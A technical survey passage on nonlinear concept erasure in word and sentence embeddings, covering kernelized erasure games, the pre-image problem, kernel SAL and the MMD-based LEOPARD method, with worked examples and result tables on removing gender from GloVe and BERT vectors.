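LEACE has the same problem on real data. The paper also used LEACE, with a covariance estimate adjusted for small samples, to erase hand-object contact (whether a hand is touching an object) from the features of V-JEPA2, a video model. On one dataset, AUROC after erasure fell from 0.876 to 0.647 as the number of samples for fitting LEACE grew from 100 to 6,000. On another, it fell from 0.927 with 100 samples to 0.626 with 4,000. Part of the remaining signal may have another cause because, as He and colleagues point out, a linear score can still be informative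 under AUROC when the classes have equal means.

Testing on the data used for fitting would hide the estimation error. If the eraser and the test classifier share a training sample, the sample means are exactly equal after erasure, so the classifier learns zero weights and scores 0.5, whatever the true means are. On separate data, the leftover signal can look like a second direction for the concept. In the artificial experiment, the concept had only one direction, so the leftover signal was entirely estimation error.

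## The erasure game in kernel space

Linear guardedness does not protect against nonlinear classifiers. Shao and colleagues used SAL to delete up to 30 directions from the GloVe vectors, and SVMs with polynomial and RBF kernels could still predict gender from what was left. A natural response is to run the linear eraser on kernel features instead of the original coordinates. An example with four data points shows how this works and what can go wrong when the erased features must be converted back to ordinary vectors.

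### A concept that linear erasure cannot touch

If the points $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ have the label $+1$, and $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ have the label $-1$, the label is the product $x_1x_2$. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so the cross-covariance between the points and the label is zero, and mean projection, SAL and LEACE delete nothing. A logistic regression trained on these points gives all four the same score.

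The polynomial kernel $(x^\top y + 1)^2$ corresponds to the six features

$$\Phi(x) = \big(1,\ \sqrt2\,x_1,\ \sqrt2\,x_2,\ x_1^2,\ x_2^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2\big).$$

In this space the class means differ only in the last coordinate, which is $\sqrt2$ for one class and $-\sqrt2$ for the other. The equal-means theorem applies in any vector space, so deleting that coordinate defeats every linear predictor that uses these features.

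After the deletion, it may be impossible to convert the features back into a two-dimensional vector. For example, the point $(1, 1)$ now has the features $(1, \sqrt2, \sqrt2, 1, 1, 0)$. An input with these features would need both of its coordinates to be 1 and their product to be 0, which is impossible. Finding an input whose features match a given point in feature space, or come close to it, is called the pre-image problem.

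One could settle for the closest match. The squared distance between the features of an input $(a, b)$ and the erased features of $(1, 1)$ is

$$(a^2+b^2)^2 - 4(a+b) + 6,$$

which is smallest at $a = b = 2^{-1/3} \approx 0.79$. By symmetry, the closest match for each of the four points is the same point moved about a fifth of the way towards the origin. The signs of the coordinates don't change, so their product still gives the label. The erasure was perfect in feature space and achieved nothing in the original one.

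Setting $x_2$ to zero would hide the label from any classifier, because $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would both become $(1, 0)$. But the squared distance in feature space would be 3, compared with 1.24 for the closest match. A procedure that minimizes this distance would therefore select the closest match, even though it still reveals the concept.

### The game with kernels

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space*, the conference version of *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, move the erasure game into feature space. The eraser chooses one direction $w$ to delete there, and the predictor chooses weights $\theta$. The predictor's score for an input $z$ is

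$$\theta^\top\Phi(z) - \frac{\big(w^\top\Phi(z)\big)\big(\theta^\top w\big)}{w^\top w}.$$

For an RBF kernel, $w$ and $\theta$ have infinitely many coordinates. The way around this is to write both as combinations of the training points:

$$w = \sum_{n=1}^N \alpha_n \Phi(x_n), \qquad \theta = \sum_{n=1}^N \beta_n \Phi(x_n).$$

Every inner product in the score then becomes a sum of kernel values. Let $k(z)$ be the list of the $N$ values $\kappa(x_n, z)$ and $K$ the Gram matrix of the training points. The score is

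$$s(z) = \beta^\top k(z) - \frac{\big(\alpha^\top k(z)\big)\big(\alpha^\top K\beta\big)}{\alpha^\top K \alpha},$$

and the game is

$$\max_{\alpha \in \mathbb{R}^N}\ \min_{\beta \in \mathbb{R}^N}\ \sum_{n=1}^N \ell\big(y_n, s(x_n)\big).$$

Each player now chooses $N$ ordinary numbers. Ravfogel and colleagues say that evaluating the objective once takes order $N^4$ steps, which would limit the method to a few hundred training examples. They get this figure because they write the fraction using a separate $N \times N$ table for every pair of training points, and multiply each table by $\alpha$ from both sides. There are $N^2$ tables with $N^2$ entries each. But each table is the product of a column and a row, so the double sum splits into the two factors in the numerator above. Computing $K\alpha$ and $K\beta$ once reduces the whole objective to order $N^2$ steps. For the 7,350 training words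 in the GloVe data, that is about 54 million steps instead of $3 \times 10^{15}$.

For a concept with two labels, there is no need to search for $\alpha$ at all. The equal-means theorem says that the direction to delete is the difference between the class means, now taken in feature space. So $\alpha_n$ is $1/N_1$ for the $N_1$ members of one class and $-1/N_0$ for the $N_0$ members of the other. The component that the eraser deletes from a new input is then its average similarity to one class minus its average similarity to the other. For the four points, this gives

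$$\tfrac12\big[(1+z_1+z_2)^2 + (1-z_1-z_2)^2 - (1+z_1-z_2)^2 - (1-z_1+z_2)^2\big] = 4z_1z_2 .$$

One can recover the product of the coordinates from the kernel values alone, without writing out the six features. Ravfogel and colleagues solved the kernel game by gradient steps, a year before the proof of the theorem in the LEACE paper appeared.

### Does the eraser need directions outside the data?

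Writing $w$ and $\theta$ as combinations of training features loses nothing only if the players can't do better by using directions outside the span of those features. A result that guarantees this is called a representer theorem. Ravfogel and colleagues claim one for their game, which states that if $w$ lies partly outside the span at a local optimum, projecting it onto the span gives another local optimum with the same loss.

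The proof has a gap. It splits $w$ into a part $w_U$ inside the span and a part $w_\perp$ outside it, and shows that only $w_U$ has a nonzero inner product with the data. But the deletion also divides by $w^\top w$, the squared length of all of $w$. Replacing $w$ with $w_U$ makes this denominator smaller, so the eraser removes more.

The two-feature example shows how much this matters. Suppose the features $(x_1, x_2)$ sit in a three-dimensional space where the third coordinate of every data point is zero, and let the eraser delete the direction $w = (1, 0, 1)$. Each data point becomes

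$$\big(\tfrac12 x_1,\ x_2,\ -\tfrac12 x_1\big).$$

The predictor can double its weight on the first coordinate, which keeps its squared error at $1/3$. Projecting $w$ onto the span of the data gives $(1, 0, 0)$, which deletes $x_1$ and raises the error to 1. The original $w$ is also a local optimum in the weak sense, because small changes to it leave it outside the span and don't change the error.

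When the eraser moves first, $w$ and $\theta$ can still be restricted to the span of the training points, as the method requires. Deleting a direction that lies partly outside the span never maps two different data points to the same place, so a retrained linear predictor can undo the deletion. Such a direction is the worst choice the eraser could make, so restricting $w$ to combinations of training points doesn't weaken the eraser. Once $w$ lies in the span, any part of $\theta$ outside it has no effect on the scores.

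### The Nyström approximation

Ravfogel and colleagues did not optimize the $N$-number version of the game. They used the Nyström approximation, a standard way to replace an implicit feature map with a short explicit one. Its basic version starts from the eigendecomposition of the Gram matrix, $K = U\Lambda U^\top$, and represents training point $n$ by the $n$-th row of $U\Lambda^{1/2}$. Inner products between these rows reproduce $K$ exactly. A new point gets the features

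$$\tilde\Phi(x) = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top k(x).$$

The paper's printed formula for new points has $\Lambda^{1/2}$ in place of $\Lambda^{-1/2}$. Taken literally, it would give a training point different features depending on whether the point was treated as old or new.

The faster version uses only $L$ landmark points for the eigendecomposition and describes each input by its kernel values with those landmarks. The experiments used $L = 1{,}024$. Setting up the features takes order $L^3 + L^2N$ steps. After that, the problem is the R-LACE game with 1,024-dimensional vectors, and the same alternating gradient steps apply. Projecting onto the Fantope requires an eigendecomposition of a $1{,}024 \times 1{,}024$ matrix in each round, which the paper's runtime estimate leaves out.

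Ravfogel and colleagues also say that the approximation makes the kernel game convex–concave. They infer this from their R-LACE paper, where they made the same claim about the relaxed linear game. That earlier claim is wrong because the loss is convex for both players.

### The network that maps back

The solved game yields a projection $P$ of the 1,024 features. To get word vectors that other software can use, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network $f$ that takes the original 300-dimensional vector and outputs a new one. It has two hidden layers, with 512 and 300 units, and adds its output to the original vector, so it only has to learn what to change. For each word, training minimizes

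$$\lVert P\tilde\Phi(x) - \tilde\Phi(f(x)) \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P)\,\tilde\Phi(f(x)) \rVert^2 .$$

The first term requires the new vector's features to be close to the erased features of the old one. The second penalizes any component of the new features along the deleted direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the first term already contains the second, so the objective counts errors along the deleted direction twice.

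The extra weight doesn't fix the four-point example. With the doubled penalty, the best output for each point is the point itself multiplied by $3^{-1/3} \approx 0.69$, and the label is still the sign of the product. A larger penalty makes the product smaller, but its sign stays correct for any finite penalty. A network could therefore minimize this objective perfectly and leave the concept fully recoverable.

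To check the real network, Ravfogel and colleagues measured the squared distance between the erased features and the features of the network's output, relative to the squared length of the erased features. This error averaged 1.81% over the kernels and runs, and ranged from 0.45% to 7.94%. The nonlinear features can make up an even smaller share of the squared length. For example, one of the kernels was $(0.1\,x^\top y + 1)^2$, and the word vectors had length 1. The squared length of a feature vector is then $1.1^2 = 1.21$, of which 1 comes from the constant feature, 0.2 from the linear features and 0.01 from the products of coordinates. The products make up 0.8% of the total, so a network could ignore them entirely and still have a low reconstruction error.

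### Gender in GloVe

The main experiments used the GloVe gender data, with every word vector rescaled to length 1. Ravfogel and colleagues tried polynomial, RBF, Laplace, sigmoid and linear kernels with several settings each. The Laplace kernel is like the RBF kernel but uses the sum of absolute differences between coordinates instead of the squared distance. They also tried two weighted averages of kernels, one with equal weights and one with weights that the EasyMKL algorithm had learned for predicting gender. They ran each configuration four times, always with a removed rank of 1.

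Inside the kernel space, erasure worked. A linear classifier trained on the erased features reached 50.59%, and majority accuracy was 50.58%.

The results after mapping back varied much more. The test classifier here, an SVM with the same kernel and settings as the eraser, had accuracies from 49% to 93%. The averages in the main text (59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for RBF and 75% for Laplace) don't show most of this variation.

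The settings account for nearly all of it. For a vector of length 1, the nonlinear features (all those beyond the constant and linear ones) contribute $1 - e^{-2\gamma}(1+2\gamma)$ to the squared length of its feature vector under the RBF kernel, and $\gamma^2$ under the polynomial kernel of degree 2. The table sorts the RBF kernels and the polynomial kernels with $\alpha = 1$ by this amount.

| Kernel of both eraser and test classifier | Squared length of nonlinear features | Gender accuracy after mapping back |
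|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, degree 2, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.003 | 49% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.008 | 49% |
| Polynomial, degree 2, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.010 | 49% |
| RBF, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.018 | 49% |
| Polynomial, degree 2, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 0.023 | 54% |
| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.031 | 65% |
| RBF, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 0.037 | 68% |
| RBF, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.062 | 89% |
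| Polynomial, degree 3, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 0.071 | 92% |

Accuracy never falls as the nonlinear features get larger, even though the table includes two kernel families. The polynomial kernels with other values of $\alpha$ follow nearly the same curve.

There are two possible explanations. Erasing a concept and mapping the result back may be harder with strongly nonlinear kernels, or weakly nonlinear kernels may make weak test classifiers. An SVM penalizes large weights, so it makes little use of very small features. This didn't matter before erasure, because gender was linearly detectable and every kernel reached more than 99% accuracy. Once the linear signal is gone, a classifier whose nonlinear features are tiny has almost no usable signal, whether or not the eraser has removed any nonlinear information. Many scores are exactly 49% with no variation between runs, which suggests that those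 classifiers assign every word the same label.

These results can't distinguish between the two explanations because the eraser and the test classifier changed together. The missing control is to remove gender linearly and then test the result with each of the weak kernels. If an RBF classifier with $\gamma = 0.1$ also scored 49% after linear removal, the same score after kernel erasure would be no evidence that the kernel eraser worked.

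### Can one kernel capture the whole concept?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested what they call the exhaustive RKHS hypothesis. A reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) is the feature space of a kernel, and the hypothesis is that some kernel's feature space contains the whole concept, in this case gender. Erasing the concept in that space and mapping the result back would then prevent every nonlinear classifier from recovering it. They applied the same set of test classifiers to each eraser's output, using classifiers whose settings differed from those of every eraser.

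| Test classifier | After the linear eraser | After the six other erasers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 54% | 55–65% |
| Polynomial SVM | 98% | 98% |
| RBF SVM | 96% | 93–96% |
| Laplace SVM | 93% | 89–94% |
| Sigmoid SVM | 49% | 49% |
| SVM with EasyMKL average | 98% | 97–98% |
| SVM with equal-weight average | 49% | 49–64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97% | 97% |

Classifiers could still recover gender from the vectors, whichever kernel the eraser used. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units did so with 97% accuracy after every eraser, and most of the kernel classifiers scored above 90%. Even the polynomial erasers failed against a polynomial classifier with different settings.

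The nonlinear erasers also did little better than the linear one. The sigmoid eraser lowered the accuracy of the RBF and Laplace classifiers by three or four points more, but a linear classifier still reached 65%. The results depended heavily on the test classifier and hardly at all on the eraser's kernel, which favours the second explanation for the same-kernel results. With $\gamma = 0.3$, the RBF test classifier's nonlinear features have a squared length of 0.12, higher than in any row of the earlier table. For the polynomial test classifier, it is 0.35. The equal-weight average scored 49% after purely linear erasure, which also shows that a kernel classifier can fail when no nonlinear information has been removed.

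The result for the linear classifier isolates the error that the network adds. With a linear kernel, the pre-image problem has an exact answer, the ordinary projection $Px$, so a perfect network would have left a linear classifier at about 50%, as R-LACE did. The classifier instead reached 54%, and it scored higher after all the other erasers, so mapping back also partly undid the linear erasure.

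Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the failure to each kernel having its own feature map. They add that even the linear kernel's features are not contained in those of the degree-2 polynomial kernel. That is true of $(\gamma x^\top y)^2$, but the polynomial kernels in the experiments all had a positive $\alpha$, and expanding $(\gamma x^\top y + \alpha)^2$ gives every linear feature as well as the products.

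The four points suggest a more basic reason. After the eraser deletes the product coordinate, the features still include $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, so a classifier that can multiply them recovers the label. Kernel features are highly redundant in this way because they are all functions of the same few inputs. If the features left after deleting one direction still determine the input, a sufficiently flexible classifier can compute the concept again. Hiding the concept from all classifiers would require the outputs to have the same distribution for both labels, and the kernel game does not impose that condition.

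The experiments give strong evidence against this method as a general defence, and weaker evidence about where gender is encoded. They covered only a limited set of kernels, and every transfer result depends on the network that mapped the features back from kernel space.

### Stereotypes, word meaning and professions

The WEAT scores fell by about half with every kernel. For science and art terms, the effect size dropped from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75, with p-values of 0.08 or 0.09. The linear kernel scored 0.74, the same as the RBF and polynomial kernels. R-LACE had reached 0.77 on this test by deleting one input dimension. WEAT scores depend directly on the linear geometry of the vectors, so the drop plausibly comes from the part of the erasure that all the methods share.

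Erasure hardly changed word meaning. The correlation with the SimLex-999 ratings was 0.400 before erasure and between 0.387 and 0.396 after it. Ravfogel and colleagues also list the three nearest neighbours of 30 random words before and after erasure with a polynomial kernel. Five of the 90 neighbours changed. The word "gender" lost "sexual" as a neighbour and gained "differences".

For the biographies, they used only the RBF kernel and BERT's vectors. A linear classifier retrained on the mapped-back vectors predicted professions with 74.2% accuracy, compared with 76.9% on the originals. They did not report gender accuracy or the true-positive-rate gap for this experiment, so we can't tell how much the method reduced gender information or bias. R-LACE had lost only 0.3 points at rank 1 on frozen BERT, though from a different baseline. Some of the extra loss may come from the network, which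 replaces every vector with an approximation.

### What one deleted dimension means here

R-LACE and the kernel eraser both hide gender by deleting one dimension, but they delete it from different spaces. R-LACE removes one of the 300 input dimensions, so every output lies in the same 299-dimensional subspace. The kernel eraser removes one of 1,024 artificial features, and the network then produces a 300-dimensional output that can vary in all 300 directions.

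A direction $w$ in feature space defines a function of the input, $w^\top\Phi(z)$, which may depend on every coordinate at once. In the four-point example, this function is the product of the coordinates, so it is zero only on the two axes. Together the axes aren't a subspace, because the average of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ lies on neither. The nearest pre-images still cover both dimensions. Deleting a feature therefore doesn't correspond to deleting a fixed number of input dimensions.

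The count also doesn't measure how complicated the concept is. For a concept with two labels, a rank of 1 is enough in any feature space, however complicated the boundary between the classes. For kernel methods, changes in the output vectors and in their usefulness for other tasks indicate the damage better than $K$ does.

### Other ways to use kernels

Two years earlier, Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, had carried Bolukbasi and colleagues' method into feature space. They centred the features of word pairs such as "he" and "she", ran kernel PCA on them and deleted the leading directions from every word. In most of their experiments they avoided the pre-image problem by never leaving feature space. If $\beta_k(z)$ is the component of a word $z$ along the $k$-th deleted direction, the similarity between two words after erasure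 is

$$\tilde\kappa(z, z') = \kappa(z, z') - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k(z)\,\beta_k(z').$$

This is enough for any method that needs only similarities, but it doesn't produce vectors. For tasks that need them, Vargas and Cotterell proposed approximating a pre-image of the deleted part and subtracting it from the original word vector.

Vargas and Cotterell found no clear improvement from nonlinear kernels. On GloVe, the WEAT effect size for career and family words fell from 1.75 to 1.16 with ordinary PCA and to 1.17 with the RBF kernel. An RBF classifier's accuracy on gender fell from 97.8% to 75.7% with PCA, 75.4% with the RBF kernel and only 91.4% with the Laplace kernel. They concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but allowed that another nonlinear technique might do better. But a classifier that is still right three times out of four has plenty of information left. The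 experiments therefore show only that kernel PCA on a few word pairs fails to find the nonlinear part of gender, not that this part is absent.

Their classifier test is useful in its own right. They could run an RBF classifier on the erased features without computing a pre-image, because the distances between those features can be computed from the corrected similarities. A similar test in the later game would have shown whether failures came from the eraser or the network.

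Kernel SAL, from Shao and colleagues, also stays in feature space. It uses the product of two Gram matrices, one for the inputs and one for the labels, to find the leading directions of cross-covariance between the kernel features and the labels. It then outputs new features without those directions. On GloVe, removing two directions reduced the accuracy of SVMs predicting gender with the same kernel from 99.9% to 44.5% for the polynomial kernel and from 95.7% to 50.2% for the RBF kernel.

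One direction should have been enough, and centring may again explain why it wasn't. Centring the inputs does not centre their kernel features. For example, the four points average to the origin, but their features average to $(1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0)$. A kernel method has to centre the Gram matrix, and the published description of kernel SAL doesn't include this step. Skipping it makes little difference for the GloVe experiments in the kernel game, since the two classes are almost equally common.

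The other results for kernel SAL were mixed. With BERT vectors of biographies and a polynomial kernel, profession accuracy stayed at 77% and the averaged true-positive-rate gap narrowed from 0.33 to 0.25. With the RBF kernel, accuracy rose from 61% to 68% and the gap widened from 0.23 to 0.31. Shao and colleagues call this unexpected and suspect overfitting. They had to limit training to 15,000 examples, which took about five hours on one processor. They also acknowledge that the method removes only nonlinear information that the chosen kernel represents.

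An exact solution to a kernel game had existed since 2019. Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, let the eraser output any linear function of the kernel features, without restricting it to projections. Their objective also includes a task that should remain possible. Let $J_y$ be the squared error of the best linear regression for the task label after encoding, and $J_s$ the same for the concept. The encoder minimizes

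$$(1-\lambda)\,J_y - \lambda\,J_s ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the concept matters relative to the task. Sadeghi and colleagues prove that this objective is neither convex nor differentiable, and then solve it exactly. Only the subspace of encoded features affects the two errors. If the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the column space of the centred Gram matrix, and $S$ and $Y$ hold the centred concept and task labels with one column per example, the best subspace comes from the eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues of

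$$B = V^\top\big(\lambda\,S^\top S - (1-\lambda)\,Y^\top Y\big)V .$$

The output has as many dimensions as there are negative eigenvalues, which can't exceed the number of independent task labels. With a binary task, the output is a single number. The other methods do the opposite, deleting a few dimensions and keeping the rest.

Keeping so few dimensions makes nonlinear recovery much harder. On the Adult dataset of census records, the encoder reduced 14 attributes to one dimension. A neural network with 64 hidden units then predicted gender with 67.4% accuracy, no better than always guessing the majority, while income accuracy fell only from 85.0% to 84.1%. The RBF and linear encoders did equally well on this dataset. On face photographs taken under five directions of light, the kernel encoder reduced a classifier's accuracy for the light direction from 96% to 20%, which is chance. Classifiers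 could still identify the person 86% of the time from the kernel encoder's output, compared with 81% for the linear encoder's.

Such vectors, however, are useful only for the task chosen in advance. The eraser in the kernel game is meant to preserve everything except the concept, but the information it preserves also lets another classifier recover the concept. Later methods still use the kernel in training but produce their outputs in an ordinary vector space, without a separate pre-image step. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) does this with a projection, and *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) uses a learned nonlinear map.

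## LEOPARD: low-rank projections trained with a kernel distance

Saillenfest and Lemberger introduced LEOPARD in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*. Like R-LACE, it deletes dimensions from the original vectors, but it trains no predictor. It searches for an orthogonal projection that gives the vectors of every class the same distribution, which would hide the concept from every classifier. Methods with this goal perform what He and colleagues call distributional erasure. LEOPARD uses a kernel to measure how far apart the distributions are.

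### Maximum mean discrepancy

Linear guardedness requires the classes to have equal means. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between their means in a kernel's feature space. For distributions $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,\Phi(x) - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\,\Phi(y) \big\rVert .$$

Squaring this gives a formula that needs only kernel values, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) uses as its definition:

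$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(x, y),$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are second, independent draws from $P$ and $Q$.

Suppose one class takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, and the other takes −2 and 2. Both have mean zero, so LEACE changes nothing, and MMD with a linear kernel is zero. With the RBF kernel $\exp(-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2)$ and $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.568 within the first class, 0.500 within the second and 0.309 between them. The squared MMD is therefore

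$$0.568 + 0.500 - 2 \times 0.309 = 0.450 .$$

The RBF kernel is characteristic, so its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A degree-2 polynomial kernel is not characteristic, because it compares only means, variances and covariances.

A small MMD is less informative than a zero one. With $\sigma = 10$, the squared MMD in the example falls to 0.0006, but a classifier that checks whether $|x|$ exceeds 1.5 is always right. LEOPARD reduces the risk of missing such differences by summing five RBF kernels, with $\sigma$ ranging from an eighth of the typical distance between data points to twice that distance.

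MMD can also be seen as a game. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines it as the largest difference between a function's average outputs on the two distributions, over all functions in the kernel's feature space with norm at most 1. The function that gives the largest difference corresponds to the predictor. It has a formula, so LEOPARD doesn't need to alternate between two players.

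The best function points along the difference between the class means in feature space, which is the direction the kernel eraser deletes. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that deleting this direction stops only predictors that are linear in that space. LEOPARD instead changes the input vectors until the difference between the means is small.

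This approach can solve the four-point example. Keeping only $x_1$, which hides the label from every classifier, gives an MMD of zero. Keeping only the diagonal direction $(1, -1)$ maps one class to zero and the other to $\pm\sqrt2$, which gives a squared MMD of 0.77 with $\sigma = 1$.

### Training the projection

LEOPARD builds its projection from a matrix $U$ with $D$ rows and $r$ columns. If the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, $P = UU^\top$ is the orthogonal projection onto the subspace they span. The paper's $r$ is the number of dimensions kept, so the removed rank is $K = D - r$.

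Gradient steps don't keep the columns perpendicular, so the training loss includes a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(U) = \mathrm{MMD}^2 + \gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I \rVert_F^2 .$$

The penalty adds up the squared entries of $U^\top U - I$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. With more than two classes, the first term is the sum of the squared MMDs over all pairs of classes. Pont and Garth treat matching the distributions as LEOPARD's actual criterion, and its rank and orthogonality as details of the optimization. But the criterion can't be used alone, because $U = 0$ would satisfy it by mapping every vector to zero.

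Training starts with a $U$ that keeps the first $r$ coordinates. Each step estimates the MMD from all pairs of vectors in a batch, about 34 million pairs for a batch of 8,192.

After training, $UU^\top$ is close to a projection but usually not exactly one, so LEOPARD, like R-LACE, rounds it to a projection. LEOPARD does this by setting the $r$ largest eigenvalues to 1. Saillenfest and Lemberger prove that the squared distance between the original and rounded matrices equals the unweighted penalty term.

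As long as the columns of $U$ are independent, the rounding keeps the same subspace and only restores the scale of directions that training has stretched or shrunk, so it neither adds nor removes information. It can raise the MMD, however, because shrinking a direction brings the distributions closer even though a classifier with larger weights can still recover the same information. The penalty limits how much training can lower the MMD this way.

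The loss has no term for how much information the projection keeps, so if two projections of the same rank match the classes equally well, LEOPARD does not favor the one that keeps more. The earlier method in *Fast and Efficient MMD-based Fair PCA via Optimization over Stiefel Manifold* (2021) is a form of PCA, so it looks for directions with high variance, with low MMD as a constraint. It also searches only among matrices with perpendicular unit columns, so it needs no penalty to enforce this.

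An orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two vectors only if their difference lies entirely in the subspace it keeps, and it shrinks all other distances. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* claims that the projection strictly preserves the vectors' local structure, including the distances between them, but the paper's measurements show that many neighbours change.

### The two-stage version

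If the MMD under a characteristic kernel were exactly zero, the class means would be equal. But training with a fixed rank usually leaves some discrepancy, and the loss does not ensure that the means agree. A classifier can easily use any remaining difference in means.

Cascaded LEOPARD therefore starts with an orthogonalized version of LEACE, which deletes the directions along which the class means differ. For two classes, this is mean projection and removes one dimension. LEOPARD then trains on the remaining coordinates, where the means are equal. They stay equal under any further projection, so the final result is linearly guarded on the data used for fitting. The two steps combine into one orthogonal projection of rank $r$.

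### Why matching the spread is expensive

A calculation for normally distributed classes shows why a projection may have to delete many dimensions. Let two classes have equal means and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_0$. Their distributions match after the projection exactly when

$$U^\top(\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0)\,U = 0 .$$

Suppose $\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_0$ has $p$ positive and $q$ negative eigenvalues. The eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues span a $p$-dimensional subspace in which class 1 varies more than class 0 in every direction. The subspace that the projection keeps can't contain any of those directions, so the projection has to remove at least $p$ dimensions. By the same argument, it has to remove at least $q$, so it removes at least $\max(p, q)$ dimensions in total.

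If the classes differ in spread throughout a 300-dimensional space, $p + q = 300$ and the projection must delete at least 150 dimensions. Deleting exactly 150 is enough only if $p = q$. The projection then keeps combinations of directions in which the extra spread of one class cancels that of the other, like the axes in the four-point example.

The calculation is only a rough guide in practice, because real representations are not normally distributed and a classifier trained on limited data will miss small differences. It does explain how a concept could need a removed rank of 1 for linear guardedness but one in the hundreds for nonlinear protection.

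### Word vectors

Saillenfest and Lemberger tested LEOPARD on GloVe vectors, biographies and tweets. Their test classifiers were scikit-learn neural networks trained for at most 20 iterations. Cascaded LEOPARD had to delete 175 of 300 dimensions from GloVe, and 618 of 768 from BERT's vectors for the biographies, to bring such a classifier within three percentage points of majority accuracy. On the tweets it never got that close, even after deleting 285 of 300 dimensions.

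The GloVe experiment used 21,996 words labelled as male-biased, female-biased or neutral. The first stage of the cascaded version deletes two dimensions because there are three classes. The table gives accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words, where chance is 50%, and the correlation with human ratings on 196 word pairs from WordSim-353, another word-similarity list.

| Kept ($r$) | Removed ($K$) | Gender accuracy, standard | Gender accuracy, cascaded | WordSim, standard | WordSim, cascaded |
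|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 275 | 25 | 88.8% | 87.3% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 250 | 50 | 85.5% | 80.6% | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 225 | 75 | 82.1% | 71.4% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 100 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 175 | 125 | 74.0% | 58.9% | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 150 | 150 | 70.3% | 55.9% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 125 | 175 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 200 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 75 | 225 | 57.3% | 50.7% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
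| 50 | 250 | 54.1% | 50.4% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 275 | 51.1% | 50.1% | 0.24 | 0.49 |

The original vectors scored 100% for gender and 0.70 on WordSim. LEACE, which removed two dimensions, left gender accuracy at 96.3%.

To get below 52%, the standard version had to delete 275 dimensions, compared with 175 for the two-stage (cascaded) version. Its WordSim correlation fell to 0.24, while the cascaded version's was 0.64. Every cascaded projection is also available to the standard version, so its difficulty comes from its loss or its search, not from the limits of linear projections.

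Words kept their meaning fairly well after erasure removed 175 dimensions, but their neighbourhoods changed more. The paper compared the half of the dataset nearest to each word before and after erasure, and found an overlap of 76%, where chance would give 50%.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* doesn't test INLP, R-LACE or the kernel eraser, but INLP's accuracy can be estimated from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022). That paper introduced FaRM, which trains a neural network to transform the vectors. FaRM's gender accuracy on GloVe was 32.4 points lower than INLP's. Saillenfest and Lemberger quote 53.9% for FaRM from earlier work, so INLP's accuracy would be about 86.3%, close to the 85.0% in *Null It Out*. Cascaded LEOPARD reached about the same level after deleting 25 dimensions. After the kernel eraser, a neural network still predicted gender with 97% accuracy,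 though on a dataset without the neutral words.

### Biographies

BERT, with frozen weights, again encoded each biography as a single vector. The test classifiers initially predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with 80.0%. Always guessing the most common label would score 53.5% for gender and 33.5% for profession.

| Kept ($r$) | Removed ($K$) | Gender, standard | Profession, standard | Gender, cascaded | Profession, cascaded |
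|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 18 | 98.4% | 79.6% | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 700 | 68 | 97.0% | 79.5% | 93.7% | 78.5% |
| 600 | 168 | 95.6% | 79.1% | 86.3% | 76.7% |
| 500 | 268 | 93.4% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 400 | 368 | 91.6% | 78.4% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| 300 | 468 | 88.9% | 77.9% | 63.1% | 71.7% |
| 250 | 518 | 88.2% | 77.4% | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 200 | 568 | 85.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% | 68.1% |
| 150 | 618 | 82.1% | 75.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
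| 100 | 668 | 77.1% | 73.2% | 55.1% | 61.5% |
| 50 | 718 | 69.0% | 67.9% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| 10 | 758 | 58.8% | 53.4% | not reported | not reported |

LEACE deleted one dimension and left gender accuracy at 98.6% and profession accuracy at 79.8%. Reducing gender accuracy to 55.9% required deleting 618 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. Removing the last 1.8 points of gender accuracy required deleting another 100 dimensions and lowered profession accuracy by a further 11.4 points.

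The choice of subspace, not just the number of dimensions removed, strongly affects how well gender can be predicted. When both versions kept 150 dimensions, gender accuracy was 82.1% for the standard version and 55.9% for the cascaded one.

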